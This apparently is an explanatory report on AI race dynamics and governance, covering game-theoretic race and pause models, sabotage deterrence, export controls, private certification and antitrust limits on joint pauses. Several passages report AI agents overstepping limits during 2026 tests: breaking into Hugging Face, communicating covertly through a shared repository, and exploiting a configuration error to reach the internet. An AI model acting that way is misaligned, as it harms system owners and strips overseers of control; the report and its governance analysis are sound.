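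Society might well choose differently. Suppose a disaster also imposes a cost on outsiders, discounted at the same 25% a year. At a hazard of 0.05, racing has an expected cost to outsiders of one-sixth of that amount, while the two firms together gain 6.67 times one firm's current annual profit. Racing is then a net loss if a disaster would cost outsiders more than 40 times that annual profit. This threshold leaves out customers' gains from faster progress, but the cost of a catastrophe that killed millions of people would probably exceed it after any reasonable adjustment.

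Cooperation between companies can solve the problem at 0.20, where both would gain from pacing, but not at 0.05. In that case, somebody has to act for the outsiders, such as a government that limits how far a company may go beyond what safety research supports. Liability would do little, because a company can't pay damages after a disaster has put it out of business. If the two firms are in different countries, restraint depends on whether their governments have reason to hold back.

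### Why states might choose a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Readers can check the argument using the formulas in the appendix.

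In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes full precautions and runs no such risk, but is less likely to win. A state receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If either state loses control, each bears a cost *C*. The model also includes technological uncertainty, σ. The larger σ is, the less an advantage in capability or speed affects who wins.

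For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds for *C*:

| Assumptions | A mutual pause is stable from | Pausing pays even against a racer from |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, each state races if it thinks losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. The paper calls this world "Preemption". Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in "Trust", an assurance game. Above 8.9 times, they are in "Safe Harmony", where both pause without needing any assurance.

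A fourth world, "Subversion", appears when one state is well ahead. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice, *C* is 2, and the other assumptions are as in the first row, then the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader still wins 62% of the time, but the laggard's racing creates a risk of about 6% for both. An agreement to pause would not hold without some penalty or reward for the laggard, because it prefers racing even when it is sure the leader will pause.

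The word "moratorium" is misleading because the states in this model are choosing between careful and hasty development. When both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and collects the prize. The model has no outcome in which nobody builds it. It also assumes that full precautions remove all the danger. Miotti would reject that assumption because he sees no method in sight for controlling such systems, so on his view the model's pause is still a gamble.

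Roussel and colleagues also assume that the race ends as soon as one side wins. A careful winner therefore protects everyone, which is partly why pausing against a racer can be in a state's interest. The researchers acknowledge that in reality the loser might still build its own system. A state that paused alone would then gain less safety from pausing.

They concede that room for a moratorium looks limited now, but think it is growing because people take loss of control more seriously. They cite open letters, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. This is decent evidence of public concern, but it doesn't show how any government weighs a loss of control against winning, which is what *C* measures. The American government has also since moved towards openly rejecting global governance.

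### The case that a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*, already mentioned for its "trust dilemma", starts from the beliefs of those who want to race. It grants them two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that states are rational, understand what is at stake and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but they give three reasons why anyone who accepts both should want to avoid the race:

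- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it is finished. To avoid this, the leading state would have to keep the project secret, which is hard with such large data centres, or let the rival believe it could still win, which requires a dangerously close race.
- A system able to defeat every army would be a mortal threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. An advantage that large probably also requires very sudden progress, which would leave little time to develop methods of control.
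- Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home. An American victory could destroy the democracy that it was meant to defend.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites their work, is more specific about the first danger. It argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

How much trust the states need is less clear than the paper suggests. In its illustrative game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is the better choice for a state that thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even far from perfect verification could be enough.

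But they also assume that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome, and in the illustrative game the payoff for this outcome is only 1 lower than for a mutual race. If it were −40 instead of 0, a state would need to be about 84% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. In another example from the same paper, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. Because it considers both outcomes equally bad, it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

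The argument therefore makes a good case that mutual restraint is better than a race, but a weaker case that self-interest will produce that restraint. Katzke and Futerman want an international agreement with verification, though they think it would need little enforcement. They also limit the argument to superintelligence. They accept that with AGI, a state might gain its advantage by spreading the technology through its economy, and they think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. The trap doesn't apply to a government that wants AGI for economic growth, because that government has not accepted the premise of a decisive weapon.

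### What the companies did in 2026

The companies' conduct in 2026 gives some evidence on whether competition makes restraint impossible. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use online tools, then gradually resumed them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and work on customer products continued.

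OpenAI was also worried that Astra, an upcoming model, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it would delay the release. The large training run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and announced that it would be available soon, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities.

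Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and a further incident in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. In response, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning. Most of that training had resumed by the time the company disclosed the pause, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

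In September OpenAI announced another pause, this time on training its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

These cases refute the claim that no leading developer can slow down unless its rivals agree to. Two companies did so, and OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the model activity it covers. Neither company was simply responding to an announcement by the other, since each revealed its summer pause only after much of the work had resumed.

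The pauses are much weaker evidence that self-interest would hold developers back from a catastrophe. Each one followed incidents in which the company's own models had acted without authorisation. A factory that stops a production line after a fire behaves in the same way, whatever its competitors do. The pauses were partial, and most lasted weeks. They also overlapped, so neither company had to let its closest rival pull far ahead. Nobody outside the companies knows how often they considered a pause and decided against it, so the known cases may give too favourable a picture.

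The change to Anthropic's safety policy shows the pressure on developers not to hold back. The company had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. In February 2026, it removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer reported that the new version replaced explicit references to pausing with softer language about responsible development and risk management. Anthropic's justification, which Axios quoted in part, concerned what happens if only one developer pauses to put safety measures in place.

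A player in an assurance game would reason like this, since it wants to hold back only if others do. A company that simply found its promise inconvenient would too, so the change of policy is consistent with either motive. Six months later Anthropic paused without the promise, which suggests that a written pledge is not necessary for a short pause after an accident, though it might still matter for a long pause.

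Anthropic doesn't regard its own restraint as sufficient. In a later account of the incidents, it wrote that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities, and gave this as a reason to support "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in rules that slow its rivals as well as itself, and critics warn that such rules could protect established firms. In none of the 2026 pauses did a company hold back for many months, with no recent accident to explain it, while a rival visibly overtook it. Such a case would be better evidence on whether self-interest is enough.

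## Governing without a general agreement: technical lead, deterrence and domestic rules

If self-interest doesn't restrain developers, something short of a general agreement might. One country could get far enough ahead to proceed cautiously without losing its lead, or rivals could threaten to sabotage any project that goes too far. Governments could also regulate their own companies or make society harder to harm. If one of these routes keeps the risk of catastrophe acceptably low, collaborative governance is merely desirable for that purpose. But each route relies on some exchange of information or commitments, usually among fewer parties than a general agreement would involve.

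### Using a lead to slow down

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for keeping a lead in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. One of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage", which authoritarian governments could use to conquer other countries and control their own people completely. Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead makes development safer, because a close race would push both sides to abandon caution. A "healthy lead" would give the democracies some margin for error. They could use part of the lead to do extra work on alignment, getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

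From this position of strength, the United States would oversee the building of an international safety regime. Aschenbrenner's strategy therefore only postpones an agreement until one side can largely dictate the terms.

The strategy works only if the lead lasts longer than the safety work. Suppose a country is twelve months ahead and needs nine months to make its system safe, during which it makes no other progress. It finishes still three months ahead. But if spies cut the lead to six months, the rival overtakes it before the work is done. Nobody knows in advance how long the work will take, so nobody knows how large the lead must be. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader only slightly ahead of a hostile rival still cuts corners on safety.

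Finishing safely doesn't stop the rival either. In the example, the rival reaches the same capability three months later, perhaps without the precautions, so the leader has to persuade, pay or force it to stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, criticizes this part of the plan. They write that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war while the United States was building superintelligence, and that the United States could afterwards intimidate the Chinese government into accepting its safety rules or overthrow it with acceptable losses.

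They also doubt that the leader would use its lead to work on safety. The Trump administration seeks "global AI dominance" but, in their view, has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Trump's refusal to "integrate" with China because the United States is ahead supports this doubt, since it treats the lead as a reason to carry on instead of using it for safety. This is good evidence about the present administration, though a later one might behave differently.

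Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already criticised the strategy in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025). They argued that a race leaves less time for alignment research, diverts money and people from it, and encourages secrecy. Getting further ahead could therefore use up the safety margin that the lead was supposed to provide. They also thought that espionage might make any advantage short-lived.

A supporter of the strategy can reply that a rival who is already racing won't stop because the leader slows down, but the strength of that reply depends largely on whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see no sign in China's public conduct that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the claim that China is racing almost entirely to people associated with the United States. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective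 Altruism Forum, makes the stronger claim that describing AI as a national security contest helps create one. Public conduct is limited evidence, since a government with a secret project would try to appear not to be racing. But if China isn't racing yet, a highly public American effort to stay ahead could create the close race that Aschenbrenner wants to avoid.

### The winner as a world government

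Suppose the leader does succeed. The research organisation Forethought considers what might follow in *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note that it describes as work in progress. It argues that the first AGI project could become a world government without anyone having planned it, in three steps:

1. Somebody has to decide whose instructions the AGI follows. The obvious choice is the project's own board, which would then also control the systems that the AGI goes on to build.
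2. If AI then improves itself fast enough, the project soon has superintelligence. It might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up.
3. At that point the project decides what happens to everyone else. It could hand power back, but only if it chose to.

The argument assumes that alignment is achievable and that the improvement is fast, long-lasting and concentrated in one project. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, no project will get that far ahead. Forethought says only that nobody can rule out faster progress. It considers a private company the least likely to end up governing the world, because its own government could take it over. A government project has no such authority above it, but other countries could demand access to the system by threatening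 war or withholding parts needed to make chips.

Relying on a technical lead might avoid a catastrophe and still fail to produce a legitimate outcome. To address this, Forethought proposes a joint project run by a coalition of democracies under an explicitly temporary arrangement. Each member would have a fixed number of votes, so that none could gain power by increasing its population, which might include digital people. The votes would also be weighted, because under one vote per country, around 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

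Forethought doesn't want to give every country a vote. It doubts that the United States would give up that much power, and fears that asking it to would make it more likely to go ahead alone. It also thinks the moral gain would be small. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it only about tenfold. Anyone who thinks that all the people affected have a claim to a say will reject this way of counting, because it makes leaving out more than seven billion people look like a minor flaw.

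The countries left out would have reason to steal the system, take shortcuts on safety or attack the project. Forethought therefore wants to offer them large benefits and "credible reassurances" that the coalition won't later violate their sovereignty. So even a coalition that succeeds in taking the lead seems to need to make these countries a promise, and one that is hard to trust, because nobody could punish a coalition with superintelligence for breaking it.

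### Allies, Singapore and the November chip rules

A technical lead also depends on partner governments. The United States needs their help with minerals, chip manufacturing and AI infrastructure, according to ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The State Department launched Pax Silica, an American-led group, in December 2025 to provide this help. According to VOA, the department said it aimed to reduce reliance on suppliers who could use that reliance as leverage, and denied wanting to isolate any country. Remarks published by the Hudson Institute are more combative, describing the initiative as the supply-chain part of an AI race that requires "a comprehensive victory" on three fronts.

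The supply-chain declaration of 15 November 2026 is called the San Francisco Declaration, and its ten signatories all take part in this group. Its text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), covers sensitive technology whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, and critical infrastructure that AI supply chains rely on, such as ports, energy systems and communications networks. The signatories reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing their own policies, and resolve to set up working groups. The text contains no penalties or inspections. It may help the coalition get ahead, but it doesn't commit the signatories to slowing development or using their lead to work on safety.

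On 16 November, one day after the signing, the US Commerce Department released new rules on advanced chips. The United States already banned the sale of many such chips to China, but Chinese companies could legally rent them in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that this remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

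The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the rules, suppliers of advanced chips need an American licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The rules can also apply to chips already in place if the data centre later starts to serve such customers.

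Exporters also need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and Singapore, because the Commerce Department thinks smugglers are more likely to divert them from there. American companies operating in those countries can qualify for an exemption (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before. Its government replied that it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026).

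The United States imposed these rules without a treaty, but it can't easily enforce them alone. Its control over the technology gives it legal reach into other countries' data centres, and the Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion. Enforcement still depends on facts that American officials can't easily collect, such as who ultimately owns a customer of a data centre in Malaysia. The Malaysian government plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. In The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, Singapore's home affairs ministry complains that American investigators did little to help with its inquiry into chip sales, despite repeated requests. Export controls work better when governments share information with each other, and Singapore has less reason to share it with a partner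 that does little to help and then lists it as a smuggling risk.

The rules also leave gaps. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that they are not a ban, because officials will consider licences case by case. Chinese companies can still rent data centres inside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Even if the rules ended all remote access abroad, the estimate above implies that China would keep about three quarters of its computing. The American lead might grow, but China would still be a rival.

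American policy has also been inconsistent. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compares Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner expected a stronger security response, but commercial deals and looser export controls followed. For example, the United States has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If a president loosens export controls to get a trade deal, a technical lead that depends on those controls can shrink.

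China treats the coalition as hostile. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses it of blockading the AI supply chain. Keeping a lead therefore means collaborating with allies instead of China, and probably makes the eventual agreement that Aschenbrenner wants harder to reach.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Deterrence doesn't require anyone to be ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, predict that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead into lasting dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each side holds back because it expects the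 other to sabotage any bid for superintelligence.

The threat escalates through a list of steps that Mr Beastly, a user of the forum LessWrong, quotes from the paper. The list starts with espionage and covert sabotage, including blackmail and hacking, followed by open cyberattacks, attacks on nearby power plants, other physical attacks, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. The early steps give a state a chance to stop a project without killing anyone, and they make its more violent threats easier to believe. Mr Beastly objects that this sounds like a hot war, yet the paper dismisses a moratorium on AI as "aspirational, but not a viable plan".

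A simple example shows how reliable a threat of sabotage has to be. Suppose a state gains 10 if it reaches superintelligence first, loses 5 if a rival sabotages the attempt, and gets 0 if it doesn't try. If *q* is the probability of successful sabotage, trying is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 5*q*, which is positive when *q* is below two thirds. But sabotage succeeds only if the rival notices the project in time, decides to act and then does enough damage. If these steps have chances of 90%, 80% and 80%, the chance of all three is only about 58%, and the state goes ahead. To deter it, each would have to be about 88%. A harsher response could deter the state with a lower chance of success. If the state expected to lose 40, a 20% chance of sabotage would be enough, but a threat that harsh is harder to believe when both sides have nuclear weapons.

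Detection is a weak point because, as Rendall and colleagues note, AI is hard to count, unlike aircraft or missiles, and experts' measurements of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A data centre that trains a dangerous system looks much like one that trains a customer service assistant. If genuine bids for superintelligence are rare, even good intelligence will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 200 large projects are genuine bids, and a spy agency correctly flags 9 of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 190. It raises 28 alarms, of which 19 are false. A state that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects, but if it waited for certainty, it might act too late.

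The threshold for an attack is just as difficult to set. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, especially while many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. They also doubt that cyberattacks alone would be enough. But they don't rule out an attack, because the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The threat would then be least believable early on and become more believable as acting on it grew more dangerous.

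Either weakness could lead to war through miscalculation. Two governments may judge the balance of power differently, and a covert cyberattack may leave one of them weaker than it realises when it enters a confrontation. Commanders would have little time to decide and a lot of data to consider, some of it perhaps faked by a third party. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, states have less reason to panic about a rival's progress, but they could still be quick to attack if they wrongly believed they were about to lose their deterrent.

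*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the idea against its critics, repeating that capable states would probably threaten sabotage in any case and that deterrence needs "the right set of stabilizing measures". If this forecast is right, objecting that sabotage is dangerous is no use, because governments will resort to it whether or not anyone recommends it. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* breaks the forecast into separate claims and reviews the grounds for each. Governments have not yet behaved as the forecast predicts. Companies in both countries train ever larger models in known locations, and neither government has publicly threatened to attack the other's data centres. That could mean the threat is empty, or only that neither government thinks its rival is close to superintelligence.

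Sabotage deterrence needs no treaty and no trust in the other side's goodwill, but it does need a shared understanding of red lines. The parties would have to tell each other which projects they consider threatening and how they would respond, and each would need some way to show that an innocent project was innocent. They would therefore still be exchanging reliable information and commitments, even if the commitments were threats. Deterrence also conflicts with the strategy of keeping a technical lead, because no country can keep a large lead for long if sabotage works.

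### National law and private certifiers

Many of the harms that worry governments come from companies in their own jurisdiction, which they can regulate without an international agreement. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a law that would let the government authorise private bodies to certify the developers of the most advanced AI. A developer could choose to submit to one of these bodies and, if it met a heightened standard of care, would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers do with its models. The government would supervise the bodies and could authorise as many as it likes, so that they compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

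Ball is a policy researcher who expects AI to match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. He prefers this arrangement because nobody yet knows what good rules would contain. He estimates that an expensive AI capability costs a tenth as much about a year later, and new training methods have already made some legal definitions obsolete. He thinks a single state regulator would adapt too slowly. He also wants the law to apply to companies instead of particular models, because companies change their models almost weekly. He aims for "a modicum of order" because he considers complete control of AI development unachievable.

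He considers international governance ill suited to the period in which advanced AI is arriving, though he doesn't dismiss it. His wider argument suggests that national practice should come first, because competing certifiers could discover which tests and safeguards work, whereas an early treaty might lock many countries into the wrong ones. He argues that nobody can predict which rules will make sense after the transition, partly because AI will also change what governments can do. An advocate of a treaty could answer that national experiments are useful only if there is time to learn from them, and that some mistakes with AGI might not allow a second attempt.

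Because the scheme is voluntary, it also has to be worth joining. Suppose certification costs a developer $30 million a year, and the developer expects a 2% chance each year of paying $1 billion for its customers' misuse. Protection is then worth $20 million a year, so the developer stays out. At a 5% chance, protection is worth $50 million and the developer joins. The scheme therefore works best where courts already make developers pay. Victims also lose the right to sue a certified developer over misuse, so the scheme makes people safer only if certification prevents more harm than the fear of lawsuits did.

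The reward is legal protection when customers misuse a company's AI, but some dangers don't involve misuse. No customer had misused anything when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A certifier could still insist on safer testing, but a company worried mainly about accidents like this would gain little from the protection. Competition among certifiers, which Ball values, could also tempt them to attract clients by being lenient. His safeguards against this rely on the government noticing it.

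Ball's voluntary scheme is also weaker than a mandatory national limit, because a firm that prefers to race can decline to join. Neither kind of law applies to developers abroad or to people who download a foreign model and remove its safeguards. Ball concedes that developers can't guarantee safeguards on models they release for anyone to download and modify.

Ball's framework replaces only one level of collaboration. Developers would give private bodies reliable information about their systems and commit themselves to standards in return for a promise from the state. Ball counts it as an advantage that such a body could help competing companies share safety information without breaking antitrust law. This is collaborative governance between companies and the public, so he is arguing about where collaboration should start and gives no reason to do without it.

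### Making the world harder to harm

The remaining approach accepts that powerful AI will spread, and tries to make its misuse less damaging. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed it in a 2023 essay, *My Techno-Optimism*, and called it "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone much power to attack or control others. Examples include secure software, cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines against new diseases, and tools that help people judge what they read. He also favours decentralised technologies, so that protection doesn't depend on a powerful government or company.

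Defence doesn't require anyone else's agreement. A hospital can repair its software whatever China or OpenAI does, and the repair helps against any attacker. But an attacker needs only one gap. If 200 hospitals each face an independent 1% chance of a successful attack, the chance that at least one is hit is 87%. Halving the risk at every hospital lowers this only to 63%, though it also halves the expected number of successful attacks, from two to one, and backups can make each attack less harmful. Defence therefore suits dangers that do limited damage each time, but it is much less reassuring against an engineered disease that needs to escape only once.

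Nobody knows whether defenders will keep up with attackers as AI improves. Some analysts expect AI to favour attackers, for instance by helping them design biological weapons. Rendall and colleagues think it may be more feasible to steer development towards defence than to restrict AI's capabilities, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware eventually. But they say researchers still need to find out whether anyone can shift the balance this way. Better locks and vaccines wouldn't obviously protect people from a superintelligence that had escaped control and could look for weaknesses its makers had never considered. They also wouldn't settle who governs a world where one project has pulled far ahead.

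In January 2025, Buterin also discussed a temporary worldwide cut in computing power as a fallback in case a dangerous AI arrived before the defences were ready. The largest AI chips would run only with regular approval from international bodies. This would require far more collaboration than anything Ball proposes.

Defence benefits from smaller acts of cooperation too. A repair protects more hospitals if the person who finds the flaw tells the other hospitals. On alignment, Rendall and colleagues argue that no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a country that finds a method of control has reason to share it, even with an adversary. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could do so without a treaty or a Soviet promise in return, because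 each side was safer if the other kept control of its weapons.

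## Harms that collaboration itself can cause

The United States took little risk when it told the Soviet Union about its nuclear safety devices, because neither side had to rely on the other afterwards. Closer collaboration carries more risk. Companies that depend on the same testing service will all suffer if it fails, and rivals who agree to slow down for safety may also profit from slowing down. If such harms are large enough, joint governance could be a mistake even where going alone is dangerous.

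### Reasons to collaborate, and what can go wrong

Critch and Krueger give three reasons for institutions to govern AI jointly: doing so allows fair representation of different views, pools what the institutions know, and gives shared aims such as survival more weight against aims that only one institution has. As an example of the third, suppose a company would endanger the public to release a product early, and a government would do so for a military advantage. Neither cares about the other's aim, but both would suffer in a disaster, so when they decide together, safety has two supporters and each private aim has only one. Joint decisions lose this advantage if both want the same dangerous thing, such as beating a third party to AGI.

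They also name four pitfalls: fragility, interference, groupthink and collusion. Fragility means institutions that depend on each other can fail together. Suppose three developers each have a model with the same dangerous flaw, and each developer's own testers miss such flaws 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one flawed model gets out, but only a 0.1% chance that all three do. If the developers instead share one better evaluator, which misses the flaw 4% of the time, both chances become 4%. The shared evaluator is safer if a single release is enough to cause a disaster, but more dangerous if people could cope with one bad model by switching to another.

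Interference happens when the institutions' operations affect each other in ways nobody expected. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they had begun to communicate through a software repository that their separate test environments shared, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. This happened inside one company, but a testing centre used by several developers would probably have more such connections, and fewer people who knew about all of them. Joint emergency rules can also cause interference. Critch and Krueger point out that shutting down many AI systems at once may be dangerous even if shutting down any one of them is safe. If developers agreed to switch off similar models whenever one proved dangerous, a hospital whose main and backup systems used those models could lose both at once.

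In groupthink, people adjust their beliefs to match the group's, which can cancel the benefit of pooling knowledge. If five experts each judge correctly 80% of the time whether a model is safe, and they judge independently, a majority of them is right 94% of the time. If four of them follow the first to speak, the group is right only 80% of the time, though its unanimity makes it look more reliable. A committee of developers and evaluators who trained together and read the same research could easily behave this way. In larger groups, each member may also feel less responsible for acting, so a danger they all know about can go unaddressed.

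### How competition law treats a joint slowdown

Collusion means using collaboration to gain too much power over other institutions or the public. Competition law exists to prevent it, and may forbid developers from slowing down together even if they sincerely want to avoid a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why Anthropic's lawyers might advise against doing so.

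Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they ordinarily treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal regardless of the justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

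How risky a pause is depends on its design. Felstead uses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until they meet safety thresholds. He compares three versions:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement.
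- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, a court may well find it illegal without considering safety at all.

The features that make a pause dependable, such as commitments, inspections and penalties, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. A private pause therefore carries more legal risk the more closely it fits the definition of collaborative governance. The unspoken restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model would probably carry less legal risk, but firms can't always sustain it.

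Arguing that collaboration protects public safety may not shield a company from antitrust law. An American engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the Sherman Act assumes that competition gives better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. Even so, a company would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

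Companies cannot rely on a friendly administration either. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that competition enforcers should be wary of intervening in AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). But his reason was that at least five leading labs kept overtaking one another, and a joint slowdown would interrupt that competition. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could also sue regardless of what the federal government decided.

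European Union law is even more explicit, as Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union specifically prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The treaty allows an agreement that promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition from a substantial part of the market. Developers could argue that consumers benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, but a pause by every leading developer might fail the last condition.

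On 23 February 2026 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on new guidance for collaboration between businesses. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, welcomed the inquiry and argued that collaboration in AI can strengthen competition. Several other submissions asked for protection for safety work, but the new guidelines were still only a possibility when Felstead wrote in June. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect safety collaboration from competition law, perhaps by copying an existing exemption for companies that share information about cybersecurity. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes a narrower proposal, and criticises American companies for not working together to stop Chinese labs from copying their models' abilities. An exemption for sharing information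 would help companies warn each other about dangerous models, but it wouldn't cover a promise to stop building them.

Felstead considered a statute the cleanest solution, though he saw no sign of one. If the law required developers to stop at certain levels of capability, a company that obeyed would not be conspiring with anyone. Competition law therefore hinders private pacts more than it hinders slowing development, and it strengthens the case for involving governments.

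### Whether pacing protects established companies

Critics suspect that the companies have a financial reason to want governments involved. Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, argues that AI companies can't make a profit because customers switch so easily that each company has to keep paying for better models. If two companies each spend $15 billion a year on new models to keep their customers, and both cut this to $10 billion, each saves $5 billion a year. If only one cuts back, it loses customers. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the race on safety, and an agreement to slow development would end both.

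According to Doctorow, competition law and Chinese open-weight models stand in the companies' way. Anyone can download and run these models, and he estimates that they are only four months behind the best American ones. He thinks warnings about superintelligence could win the companies permission to stop competing and a ban on those models. As evidence that large technology companies want to avoid competition, he cites their secret agreement not to recruit each other's top engineers.

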